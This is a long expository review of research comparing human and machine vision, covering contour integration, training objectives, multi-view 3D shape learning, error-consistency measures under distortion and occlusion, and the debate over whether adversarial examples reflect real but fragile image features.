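People can recognise a pan from a few disconnected pieces of its outline. Psychologists call this contour integration, and it helps in daily life because objects often hide parts of one another. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) tested it in 50 people and 1,038 models. They replaced the outlines of everyday objects with round dots or with short line segments that followed the direction of the outline, at nine densities. Participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose from 12 categories, so guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

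People still got half the answers right when only 35% of the fragments were left. Most models with ImageNet labels barely beat guessing. To give the models a better chance, the researchers fitted a simple classifier to each one's internal representation, using 120 other fragmented pictures at each density. Averaged over all conditions, including intact photographs, people scored 59% and the best of these models scored 55%. Only models trained on about five billion pictures, nearly 4,000 times as many as ImageNet contains, came close to people. GPT-4o, an OpenAI vision-language model from 2024, also came close, without a fitted classifier.

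The number of training pictures correlated with accuracy at 0.81, accounting for about two thirds of the variation between models. Computation per picture correlated at only 0.33, and architecture family mattered less than either. People did better with line segments than with dots, which suggests that they use the direction of each piece to join it to the next. Models also did better with segments, and the difference was larger in those trained on more pictures. Many neuroscientists attribute contour integration to sideways connections between cells in the first visual area of the brain. The models have no such connections, so training data can apparently produce at least some of this ability without them.

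But the largest picture collections differ from ImageNet in more than size. Many consist of captioned pictures from the web, so models trained on them often had a different objective as well as more data. Lonnqvist and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence is observational. Their one controlled experiment suggests that well-chosen pictures can partly replace a huge number of ordinary ones. They trained small ResNets on ImageNet together with fragmented versions of its pictures, and these reached a higher shape bias than a larger network trained on style-transferred pictures. They also became slightly worse at recognising ordinary photographs. Intact outline drawings did not have the same effect, so the benefit seems to come from having to join the pieces. Photographs on the internet usually show their subject whole and unobstructed, which may be why models need so many of them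 to learn what people learn from cluttered rooms.

### Learning which pictures are likely

A classifier only has to estimate p(y | I), the probability of a label y given a picture I. A generative model has to learn p(I), how likely the picture itself is. The two are parts of one quantity:

log p(I, y) = log p(y | I) + log p(I)

*Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* varies the objective while keeping the architecture, size and data fixed. Its 11 networks differ in a weight α, which runs from 0 for pure classification to 1 for pure generation. The study compared them with people on six tests, including judgements of how glossy a surface looks, disagreement over ambiguous pictures, and which parts of a picture help to identify the object. On every test, a network with an intermediate weight matched people most closely. The best weight was 0.3 for the informative parts of a picture, 0.8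 for ambiguous pictures, and usually 0.5 to 0.6 for the other tests.

Shape bias rose steadily with α, to nearly 70% in the best mixed networks. A mixture did best on the cue-conflict test because the measure of distance from people included accuracy as well as shape bias. Some of its advantage over pure generation is unsurprising, since a network that never learned to assign labels will do badly on a test that requires them. The results on gloss are more informative. An earlier study had found that a generative model predicted human judgements of gloss better than a classifier did, but the two had different architectures. With the architecture fixed, pure classification did better than pure generation, and an even mixture did better than both.

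The shrinking of pictures that Wolff and colleagues identified in Imagen can't explain this trend, because all 11 networks received their pictures in the same form. The study's own explanation is that a classifier can do well by finding one patch of texture that predicts the label, whereas a model that estimates how likely a whole picture is must also learn how the picture's parts fit together. This is plausible, and if it's right, the training objective matters more than Hermann and colleagues' experiments suggested.

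### Seeing an object from several sides

A photograph shows an object from one side, but people walk around objects and turn them over. O'Connell, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human-Level 3D Visual Inferences With Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether this difference matters. Participants saw an object and chose which of two other pictures showed the same object from a new viewpoint. The 200 participants were right 89% of the time. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were right 70% of the time, and those trained on style-transferred pictures 68%, while guessing would give 50%. Training that raises shape bias evidently does not teach a network about three-dimensional form.

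The researchers then trained two versions of each of three architectures on digital models of more than 30,000 objects. One version processed single views, and the other had to relate two views of the same object, for example by producing the second from the first. The single-view versions did worse than the standard networks. The multi-view versions came close to human performance, but did less well on kinds of object absent from their training.

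In *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) used a model called VGGT, which had learned from sets of pictures, each set showing a natural scene from several positions. It was trained to work out where the camera had been and how far away each visible point was. VGGT has a general transformer architecture with no built-in geometry.

The test showed two views of one object and one view of another, and the task was to pick the odd one out. The objects ranged from chairs and tables to computer-generated nonsense shapes, which can't be recognized by name. They came from a benchmark introduced in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models* (2024), on which people had easily beaten every model tested. The new comparison used answers from more than 300 people.

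VGGT had never trained on this task, so the researchers needed a way to get an answer from it. They used the confidence that it attaches to its estimate of depth at each pixel. Leaving aside a term for smoothness, its training minimises

c × e − k log c

where e is the error in depth, c is the confidence and k is a constant. High confidence multiplies the cost of an error, but low confidence has a cost of its own, so the best choice is c = k/e. The model therefore learns to be confident where it expects small errors. Two views of the same chair help it to work out depth, while a view of a different chair does not. The researchers gave it the three possible pairs of pictures and took the odd one out to be the picture whose pairs had the lowest confidence.

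On a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means no mistakes, VGGT scored 83.0%, people 78.9% and DINOv2, which learns from single images, 28.5%. Each question offered three pictures to choose from, so these scores correspond to about 89%, 86% and 52% correct answers. The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant.

People were also more accurate on trials where VGGT was more confident. Bonnen and colleagues sorted the trials into 30 groups by the gap in confidence between the matching and non-matching pairs. People were right 63.0% of the time in the least confident group and 92.5% in the most confident. The correlation across groups was 0.83, though averaging within groups removes much of the noise in individual trials. People also took longer on trials that VGGT solved only in its later layers, with average times rising from 3.2 to 4.2 seconds. The correlation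 between layer and response time was only 0.16 after the researchers controlled for confidence. They caution that people and the model may solve the problems in different ways and simply have difficulty with the same ones.

Some of the 54-point gap between VGGT and DINOv2 may come from how they were tested. VGGT uses DINOv2 as its first stage, so the two start from the same features. But VGGT processed two pictures together and its answers were read from its confidence, whereas the researchers gave DINOv2 one picture at a time and compared the resulting representations. Multi-view training also doesn't guarantee success, since three other multi-view models fell short of human accuracy. And because the task has no category names, it doesn't show whether VGGT would group a cat with elephant skin with other cats.

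### Sufficient, but necessary?

If adding an ingredient to a model's training leads it to use shape in a human-like way, that ingredient is sufficient, at least in combination with everything else the model has. Showing that an ingredient is necessary is much harder, because every way of learning without it would have to fail. None of the ingredients above is necessary for a high score on the cue-conflict test, since altered photographs, infant eyesight and fragmented outlines each raised the score without the others.

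It is less clear what makes a model rely on solid shape. O'Connell and colleagues conclude that multi-view objectives are "necessary but not sufficient". Their results on unfamiliar kinds of object show that these objectives are not sufficient, but "necessary" is too strong, because a larger single-view network with a better objective might succeed where theirs failed. Bonnen and colleagues found that even the largest DINOv2 reached only about half of human accuracy, which makes it more plausible that multi-view objectives are necessary but doesn't prove it.

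Experiments that restrict a learner's experience are a better test. Chicks can recognise objects by shape after growing up in a chamber with a single virtual object. In *Computational origins of shape perception*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2025) built a simulated copy of the chamber and recorded 80,000 images from an agent moving around in it. Before training, their transformers grouped objects by colour. The transformers then learned from these images to give similar representations to moments close together in time, and after this training they grouped new objects by shape. When the researchers restricted where the agent could look or move, this ability did not develop. Varied views therefore seem necessary for this kind of learner. But the alternative cue was colour, not texture, so the result may not apply to the cat in elephant skin.

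Similar evidence from animals and people is harder to interpret. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks raised with objects that had surfaces learned to recognise them, while chicks raised with line drawings of the same objects did not. Surfaces may therefore help an animal learn about shape, even though a network can rely on them instead of learning about shape. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* describes a study of people born with dense cataracts. Those who had gone more than five or six months without patterned vision were later worse at detecting contours that the visual system has to fill in. Early vision seems to matter for joining up outlines, but these infants had missed both sharp and blurred patterns, so the study can't show whether starting with blurred vision helps.

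A more direct test for models would be to retrain VGGT on the same number of pictures, with the same depth information but only one view of each scene. If it still matched people, multiple views would not be necessary. Not every learner needs five billion pictures. The chicks needed only one object, though evolution may have given them a head start.

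## Do people and models fail on the same distorted images?

A model that has learned to recognise cats by shape may still miss cats that people see easily. On clear photographs, people and good models make too few errors for a useful comparison. Blur, noise and low contrast produce more errors, but accuracy doesn't show which pictures caused them. If a person missed the small cats and a model missed the cats on patterned rugs, their accuracy could still be equal.

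Distortion can also change a single model in ways that its accuracy doesn't show. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 vision-language models multiple-choice questions about pictures with 19 kinds of distortion. Mild distortion sometimes raised accuracy while making the models' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. The researchers chose questions on which distortion tended to change models' answers, so such shifts are probably rarer on other questions.

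### Counting shared errors

Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure called error consistency in *Beyond accuracy*. It records only whether each observer got each picture right. The observed agreement is the share of pictures that both got right or both got wrong. Two good observers will agree on most pictures by chance, simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for the agreement we would expect if their errors were unrelated:

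expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The first product is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both are wrong.

If both observers are 80% accurate, the expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Suppose that they actually agree on 84 pictures out of 100, with both right on 72 and both wrong on 12. Then

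kappa = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

Each observer made 20 errors, and 12 of these were on the same pictures, whereas chance would give four. A kappa of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, 0 means they share no more errors than expected by chance, and a negative value means they tend to fail on different pictures.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give kappa a more intuitive meaning. For two equally accurate observers, kappa would be 0.5 if one copied the other's successes and failures on half of the pictures and performed independently on the rest.

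This interpretation fails when the person and the model differ in accuracy. If a person gets 70% of the pictures right and a model gets 90%, they can agree on at most 80%, even if the person also misses every picture that the model misses. The agreement expected by chance is 66%, so kappa cannot exceed 0.41. A model can therefore look less human-like just because it is better at the task. If the model makes no errors, kappa is zero whichever pictures the person misses.

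### From fragile networks to accurate ones

Early networks were much more fragile than people. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, tested people and three convolutional networks on 12 kinds of distortion. People had the same 16 categories and brief exposure as in the cue-conflict experiment. The networks did about as well as people when only the colours changed, but people did better on every other distortion, including blur, noise and rotation. As the pictures got worse, people continued to spread their answers over all 16 categories, while the networks increasingly gave the same few answers. Under strong noise, ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

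The researchers then trained new networks on distorted pictures. A network trained on one distortion beat people on that distortion, but usually gained little on the others and sometimes got worse. People, by contrast, can recognise a friend in a shower of confetti without practice. The most striking failure involved two kinds of noise that look much alike to people. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. When the researchers trained a network on many distortions but left out one of these two, it correctly identified only 11–14% of the pictures with the missing noise. Guessing would give about 6%, and a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

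The first measurements of error consistency, in 2020, made the networks look even less human. On the cue-conflict images, pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.331, while ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.068 with people. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the visual system of primates, did no better, at 0.066, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. These images exaggerate the difference, because the correct answer is the shape and the networks of the time tended to classify by texture. But Geirhos and colleagues also found kappas close to zero for line drawings, which have no texture.

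Model accuracy improved quickly after that. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures. Twelve sets used distortions such as noise and low contrast, and the other five were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and pictures restyled as paintings. According to a later review, *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023), models trained on at least 14 million pictures came close to human accuracy, and two surpassed it. The table compares those two, Noisy Student and the larger vision transformer, with three others.

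| Model | Training pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 83% | 0.169 |
| ViT-L, a vision transformer | 14 million | 73% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 71% | 0.281 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 56% | 0.208 |
| AlexNet | 1.3 million | 43% | 0.165 |

Noisy Student was almost twice as accurate as AlexNet, but its errors were hardly more like people's. Part of the reason may be that unequal accuracies limit how high kappa can be, and AlexNet was less accurate than people while Noisy Student was more accurate. But that can't explain why ViT-L, whose accuracy was close to people's, had no higher kappa than ResNet-50.

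CLIP made the most human-like errors. The amount of training data can't be the whole explanation, because Noisy Student had nearly as much. When the researchers trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images relabeled by CLIP, it showed no real improvement. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's objective did poorly on most distortions. The advantage seems to come from combining that objective with a transformer.

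The overall average also combines two different patterns. On five sets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred pictures), people were more accurate than most models, and more accurate models made more human-like errors. On the other 12, where the best models beat people, more accurate models did not make more human-like errors. The researchers interpret the first pattern as real progress. Some of it probably is, but a model's kappa had been kept low partly by the difference between its accuracy and people's, so kappa could rise as that difference shrinks even if the model's strategy stays the same.

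Most models' errors resembled other models' errors far more than they resembled people's, apparently because of their training data. On edge drawings, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which differ in design but were trained on the same pictures, had a kappa of 0.68. ResNet-50 and a model of the same design trained on style-transferred pictures had a kappa of only 0.10. The difference was smaller for sketches (0.74 against 0.44) and almost vanished for silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that models trained on the same pictures learn the same shortcuts.

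### How precise is the measure?

Researchers usually reported error consistency as a single number without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated the margin by bootstrapping. They drew trials at random from the real data, allowing repeats, and recalculated kappa, repeating this thousands of times to see how much it varied. With 400 trials, the range containing 95% of the results can be about 0.2 wide, which is roughly the entire gap between people and models in the 2021 study. Many individual conditions in that study had fewer than 400 trials.

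The finding that people are more consistent with one another than models are with people still holds, because it rests on an average over many conditions. The ranking of the models is much less certain, since each model's range overlapped with those of its neighbours. On Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks models by their resemblance to the brain and to human behaviour, a transformer trained as part of CLIP came first for error consistency, but any of the rest of the top ten could have been second. The researchers recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and pictures that observers get right about 75% of the time.

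### Distortions matched by human difficulty

Different distortions also have no common scale. We cannot say whether a given width of blur is more severe than a given amount of noise, and averaging over all levels mixes pictures that everyone recognises with pictures that nobody does. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) therefore measured each distortion by how much it lowered human accuracy. They used human answers from the 2021 study for 14 of its 17 sets of pictures.

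They first converted each accuracy a into ln(a / (1 − a)), which spreads out values close to 100%. The difficulty of a distortion is then

(mean for distorted pictures − mean for undistorted pictures) / standard deviation for undistorted pictures

where all three values come from the converted accuracies. For undistorted pictures, the mean was 2.14, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that leaves people 80% accurate therefore scores about −2.7, and one that leaves them 50% accurate scores about −7.6. On this scale, certain levels of blur and of high-pass filtering, which keeps only fine detail, are equally severe although the pictures look nothing alike.

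The scores fell into four groups:

- Reference: pictures with little or no distortion, which people recognise about as well as clear ones.
- Near: a moderate loss of accuracy.
- Far: a large loss, though people still recognise some of the pictures.
- Extreme: people can only guess.

The researchers left the extreme group out of their comparison with models because errors made by guessing can't be used to infer strategy. Distortions of similar difficulty tended to make people confuse categories in similar ways, much more so than the same kind of distortion at different strengths.

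Besides error consistency, Xu and colleagues used misclassification agreement, which measures how often two observers gave the same wrong answer on the pictures they both got wrong. If a person and a model both miss a blurred cat, error consistency treats this as agreement even if the person's answer was "dog" and the model's was "clock", but misclassification agreement does not. It also corrects for chance, using how often each observer gives each answer, so a model that always output "bottle" would score zero.

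When the researchers greatly reduced contrast, people mostly failed on the same pictures but gave different wrong answers. With moderate distortions, several people often gave the same wrong answer to a picture. With stronger distortions, these shared mistakes became rarer, and errors depended more on the viewer.

Xu and colleagues tested 31 models and divided each one's agreement with people by the agreement among people on the same pictures. In the near group, vision-language models and convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers. In the far group, vision-language models and vision transformers made about equally human-like errors, and both did better than convolutional networks. (This follows the paper's results; its introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers.) Vision-language models were the most consistently human-like, but no model came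 close to the level of agreement among people.

The difference between vision-language models and the rest may not be due to language, because the vision-language models also trained on far more images. The comparison between convolutional networks and transformers also has problems. The 13 convolutional networks include four versions each of three designs, so they provide much less evidence than 13 independent networks would. The researchers also counted EfficientNet, a convolutional network, as a transformer.

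Finally, pictures matched for human difficulty can still differ in how accurately models classify them. If people get half of the pictures right and a network is only guessing among 16 categories, kappa cannot exceed 0.125. The near-zero kappa values of convolutional networks under strong blur and noise may therefore partly reflect low accuracy. But their misclassification agreement, which does not have the same limit, was also very low in the far group, so the result probably holds.

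### Hidden objects and silhouettes

In *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hiding part of a picture rather than distorting all of it. They covered photographs with round patches that left between 7% and 100% of the picture visible, then tested 24 models and 27 people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. Vision-language models were more accurate than people when objects were heavily hidden. Most models trained only on pictures lost accuracy steeply, but one trained on more than 100 million pictures also beat people.

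The researchers counted how often each observer mistook each category for each of the others. Vision-language models tended to mistake dogs for bears and trucks for cars, as people do. Many models trained on pictures alone instead answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the object was, probably because the round patches looked like parts of clocks and bottles. But even the best two vision-language models reached only about half the agreement found between people, and the others' mistakes had little in common with people's.

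The researchers think language may help a model infer the hidden parts of an object. The success of the model with no language training suggests that a large enough collection of pictures can also produce high accuracy, even if it doesn't produce human-like confusions. People might have done better with more time, and the models may have used the background more than people did. A patch of road, for example, makes a truck more likely than a bear, even when little of the truck is showing.

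Most of the models discussed so far are several years old. Newer ones have trained on so much of the internet that blur and low contrast are hardly new to them. *LAION-C* (2025) uses new distortions designed to challenge such models, and it still reports error consistency with people of only 0.15 to 0.45.

The best evidence that a model can match people comes from silhouettes. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) compared 45 models with the ten people who had identified silhouettes in the original texture experiments. Thirty-four models were more accurate than people, and four of those also had about the same error consistency with people as people had with one another. All four were commercial systems, led by Claude Opus 4.6. The other 30 had a median error consistency of 78% of the human level. SigLIP, for instance, was more accurate than people but shared few of their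 errors. CLIP was about as accurate as people and nearly matched their consistency.

So the ceiling Xu and colleagues describe is not a fixed limit on what models can do. But the silhouette test used only 80 pictures, far fewer than the 1,000 trials Klein and colleagues recommend, and a larger set could easily change which models reach the human level. The result may not extend to noise or blur. Even other silhouettes can give a different result, since the vision-language models in *BareBones* did badly on the silhouettes used there.

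### What shared errors reveal about concepts

People and models can make the same errors without sharing concepts, because some pictures are hard for everyone. If blur reduces a distant cat to a few grey pixels, a person who relies on its outline and a classifier that relies on its fur texture will both miss it. Enough pictures like this would raise kappa well above zero. Xu and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why convolutional networks resemble people under moderate distortion. Shape and texture usually occur together, so observers that rely on different cues can still succeed and fail on the same pictures. Agreement under stronger distortion is better evidence of a shared strategy, as long as people can still recognise a fair number of the pictures.

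Different errors don't prove that concepts differ, either. When Wolff and colleagues blurred pictures before giving them to OpenCLIP, its errors became more like people's, although the model itself hadn't changed. Similarly, two people can have the same concept of a cat even if only one needs glasses. Low error consistency shows that two observers recognise things differently, but this may be because different amounts of detail reach them.

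The wrong answers are more informative. A model that mistakes half-hidden dogs for bears seems to represent dogs as similar to bears, as people do, while one that answers "clock" has probably responded to the round patches. But 16 answer categories capture few subtle mistakes. If "wolf" is not on the list, an observer who confuses dogs with wolves has to answer "dog" for both.

All of these tests measure recognition, which is only one use of a concept. Someone who fails to spot a cat in a blurred picture still expects cats to chase mice and land on their feet. A model could miss the same cats as people do and still make different predictions about the ones it recognised.

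## Do models rely on features that people cannot see?

An adversarial example is a photograph changed so slightly that people see no difference, but a model that recognised the original gives a confident wrong answer. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. Blur and noise, by contrast, make pictures harder to recognise for people as well as models.

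Such faint changes can matter because a picture 224 pixels square contains about 150,000 numbers. Random changes to these numbers have effects on the network's answer that mostly cancel out, but a change designed for the network moves each number in the direction that favours "gibbon", so thousands of tiny effects add up.

Many adversarial examples made for one network also fool networks with different designs or training pictures, often producing the same wrong label. Researchers did not expect this at first, and it would be a strange coincidence if the mistakes came only from accidents in one network's weights.

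### Useful but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary photographs contain patterns that people can't see but that predict the labels. By their explanation, training rewards any predictive pattern, so separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, and a change that disturbs these patterns fools many of the networks.

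Their definitions use a task with two classes, in which the label y is +1 for a cat, say, and −1 for a dog. A feature f is any rule that turns a picture x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. The feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[y × f(x)] ≥ ρ

where E means the average over all pictures. The product is positive whenever the feature points to the correct class, so a useful feature is one that correlates with the label. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if

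E[min y × f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

where δ is a change to the picture and the minimum is over a permitted set of changes, usually those below a certain size. In other words, the feature must still point to the correct class on average after the most damaging permitted change to every picture.

Suppose ear shape has a usefulness of 0.6 and the worst permitted change lowers it to 0.5. Ear shape is then robustly useful. A faint pattern spread across the whole picture might have a usefulness of 0.3, which the worst permitted change lowers to −0.5, so the pattern points to the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues call such a pattern a useful, non-robust feature.

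These definitions depend on people only through the choice of permitted changes. A feature is therefore "non-robust" if a small change can reverse it, which does not quite mean that people cannot see it.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose labels look wrong to people. One of their sources was CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. For example, they changed a photograph of a dog slightly so that a trained network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They did this to the whole training set, trained a new network on the results, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

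In one version, they chose each new label at random, so the visible content of a picture carried almost no information about its label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as relabelling dogs as cats, so a network that relied on visible content would call every real dog a cat. The table gives accuracy on the ordinary test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet sorted into a few broad categories.

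| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed pictures, labels by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained with the fixed rule got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%, even though every picture it trained on would look mislabelled to a person. According to Ilyas and colleagues, this was possible because the faint changes that made a dog count as a cat resemble faint patterns in photographs of real cats.

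They also ran the reverse experiment with a network that had undergone adversarial training, which is training to label adversarial examples correctly. They rebuilt the training pictures to keep mainly the features that this network used. A new network trained on these pictures in the ordinary way was fairly hard to fool. When they used an ordinary network to rebuild the pictures instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance to adversarial examples. So the vulnerability depends partly on the data, not just on how networks learn.

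Unaltered photographs also contain predictive detail that people miss. Networks can reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet from pictures filtered so heavily that they look plain grey. But the detail becomes visible when the contrast is turned up, so people miss at least some of these features only because the contrast is too low for their eyes.

### Features, bugs or both?

In August 2019, the online journal Distill published several replies to the paper, along with responses from Ilyas and colleagues. One reply, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), tested whether the small changes had added faint traces of ordinary, robust features. A simple classifier that could use only ten robust features reached 23.5% accuracy when trained on the random-label pictures, but only 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-rule pictures. This leakage therefore explains part of the random-label result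 in the table, but apparently none of the 43.7% from the fixed-rule pictures.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the changes to the pictures were needed. He trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, and kept only the training pictures that it got wrong, labelled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these 18,768 unaltered pictures got 49.7% of ordinary test pictures right. He then used a network trained on handwritten digits to label pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on these labelled clothing pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace argues that a trained network's wrong answers carry information about what it has learned, and that a second network can recover this information.

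Ilyas and colleagues replied that this is compatible with their claim. A network that associates green with frogs may label a horse on grass "frog", and a second network can learn the same association from that label and use it to recognise real frogs. I think they're right, since the second network could not do well on ordinary pictures unless what it learned was predictive. But Wallace's result makes the original experiment less surprising, because a network can learn from labels that look absurd even when the useful cue is as visible as green grass.

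The most important reply is Nakkiran's *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019). He produced adversarial examples that fooled their target network 99.3% of the time but newly trained networks only 1.7% of the time. The usual kind fooled new networks 82.5% of the time. When he repeated the fixed-rule experiment with his examples, accuracy on ordinary test pictures was 2.8%, compared with 33.2% for the usual kind. His examples seem to exploit errors in a single network rather than a predictive pattern.

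He also showed how such errors can arise in a task that has no fragile features in any ordinary sense. The network had to distinguish all-black pictures from all-white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and some wrong labels in the training set. After one pass through the data, it was hard to fool. By the end of training, it had memorised the wrong labels, and a tiny change to a picture could reverse almost any answer.

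Ilyas and colleagues accepted that both kinds of adversarial example exist. They had claimed only that useful, fragile features are partly responsible, and they pointed out that a new network learned nothing from the same examples that failed to transfer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) argue for treating examples that use such features separately from those that don't. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival explanation, superposition, which means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions and so cannot keep them fully separate.

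Nakkiran's repetition of the original experiment also shows how much the balance between visible and invisible cues can vary. One network gave the true label for 33.2% of test pictures and the answer predicted by the misleading visible content for 27.3%. When he limited the size of the changes in a different way, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%. Networks evidently learn both kinds of cue, so these results don't show that they recognise things mainly by patterns that people cannot see.

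### Predictive, but of what?

A pattern can help predict a label without being part of the thing the label names. In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020) objects to treating every pattern as either signal or noise. He adds a third category, artefacts, which come from the process of observing or analysing something and may still be useful for prediction. For example, a lens flare in a photograph was not part of the scene, but it can be used to work out where the light was.

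Buckner gives another example from his own migraines. During his time in Germany, one forest on his cycling route reliably brought on a visual aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of view. Sunlight flickering through the trees probably triggered it. This happened nowhere else in Germany, so the aura was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

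The features behind adversarial examples might be artefacts of how networks process pictures, or they might be real properties that people cannot detect. Many birds have an additional type of colour receptor and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us. Those contrasts can decide whether a mating display succeeds, so our inability to see them does not make them artefacts.

Buckner connects the problem to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before a certain time and blue after it. Every emerald seen before that time fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so something other than the evidence must make us expect the next one to be green. W. V. Quine answered that evolution gave us a sense of similarity that was useful to our ancestors. Networks have a different history, and Buckner suggests that their groupings might sometimes predict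 better than ours in fields such as protein folding, where our ancestors had no experience.

### Are people swayed by the same changes?

If the fragile features are real properties of pictures, people might also respond to them slightly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested 38 people with pictures designed to fool ten networks at once. The networks included a layer that imitated how human vision blurs away from the centre of gaze. Participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and chose between two categories, such as cat and dog. The changes to the pictures were noticeable, but a person with more time would usually still name the original animal.

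Any change might cause errors by spoiling the picture, so the researchers also showed pictures with the same change added upside down. The upside-down change affected fewer than 1.5% of the answers of networks not used to design the changes. Most people judged more than one of the three pairs of categories, which gave 91 sets of answers. In 61 of these, accuracy was lower with the adversarial change than with the upside-down one. In another test, participants had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog for a picture of an aeroplane altered so that networks would classify it as a dog. They chose the category that the change favoured more often than chance would explain.

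Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) begin *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* with what appears to be the same data, so this part is not a replication. They estimate that the adversarial change raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points compared with the upside-down one. In a follow-up with images of cats and dogs and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the adversarial change and 8.9% with the upside-down one. Part of the effect may therefore have come from changes that hid details people needed to tell the animals apart.

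Their later experiments avoid this problem. In each, about 390 people looked at two nearly identical versions of a picture for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given category. In the most convincing experiment, both versions might show an omelette, one changed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some participants had to choose the version that looked more like a cat, and others the version that looked more like a truck. Someone who merely preferred the sharper picture would choose the same version either way, but people's choices shifted with the category they were given.

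The effect was reliable but small. Across the three experiments of this kind, people chose the version that the networks favoured about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. With the smallest change, at most 2 steps on a brightness scale of 0 to 255, people chose that version on 52% of trials in the omelette experiment, while a network that had not been used to design the changes chose it on 85.3%. If each observer either followed the change or guessed, people followed it on 4% of trials and the network on about 71%.

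Some of this small effect may come from familiar cues. When people had to choose between changes designed with a transformer and changes designed with a convolutional network, they chose the transformer's about 60 to 63% of the time. The transformer's changes contained more edges, and people's choices were weakly correlated with the difference in edge strength (0.16). Faint edges that suggest a cat are shape information, which people use all the time, so the experiments don't show that people share all the features that fool networks.

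Stronger claims of agreement between people and networks have less support. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people could often guess the label a network would give an adversarial picture, even one resembling television static. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that this agreement dropped almost to chance when the choice of pictures and possible answers was controlled. Many of these pictures were visibly strange, so the dispute has little bearing on Veerabadran and colleagues' subtle changes.

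### Pictures that only the model recognises

An adversarial example involves a difference that matters to the model but not to people, and a model metamer can reveal the opposite. Feather and colleagues made metamers for each layer of a model from 400 photographs in 16 categories, adjusting noise to reduce

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

where A is the list of numbers that the photograph produces at that layer, A′ is the list that the adjusted noise produces, and the vertical bars measure the length of a list. The match is never perfect, so they kept a metamer only if it matched its photograph far better than randomly paired pictures match each other and if the model gave both the same label. People then saw the metamers for 0.3 seconds each and chose from the 16 categories.

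Metamers made from early layers look much like the original photographs, and people recognised them easily. Recognition fell for later layers, and by the last layers it was close to guessing for all ten standard models, including five trained on larger collections. Many of these late-layer metamers look like plain noise, and people's wrong answers showed no consistent pattern. The model still classified the noise as whatever the original photograph showed, such as a cat.

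Training networks without labels did not make their late-layer metamers recognisable to people, and neither did training on style-transferred pictures, which makes networks rely more on shape. Adversarial training helped considerably. Adding random changes of the same size as the adversarial ones did not, so the benefit depends on changes aimed at the network's weaknesses. Even after adversarial training, people recognised late-layer metamers less well than natural pictures.

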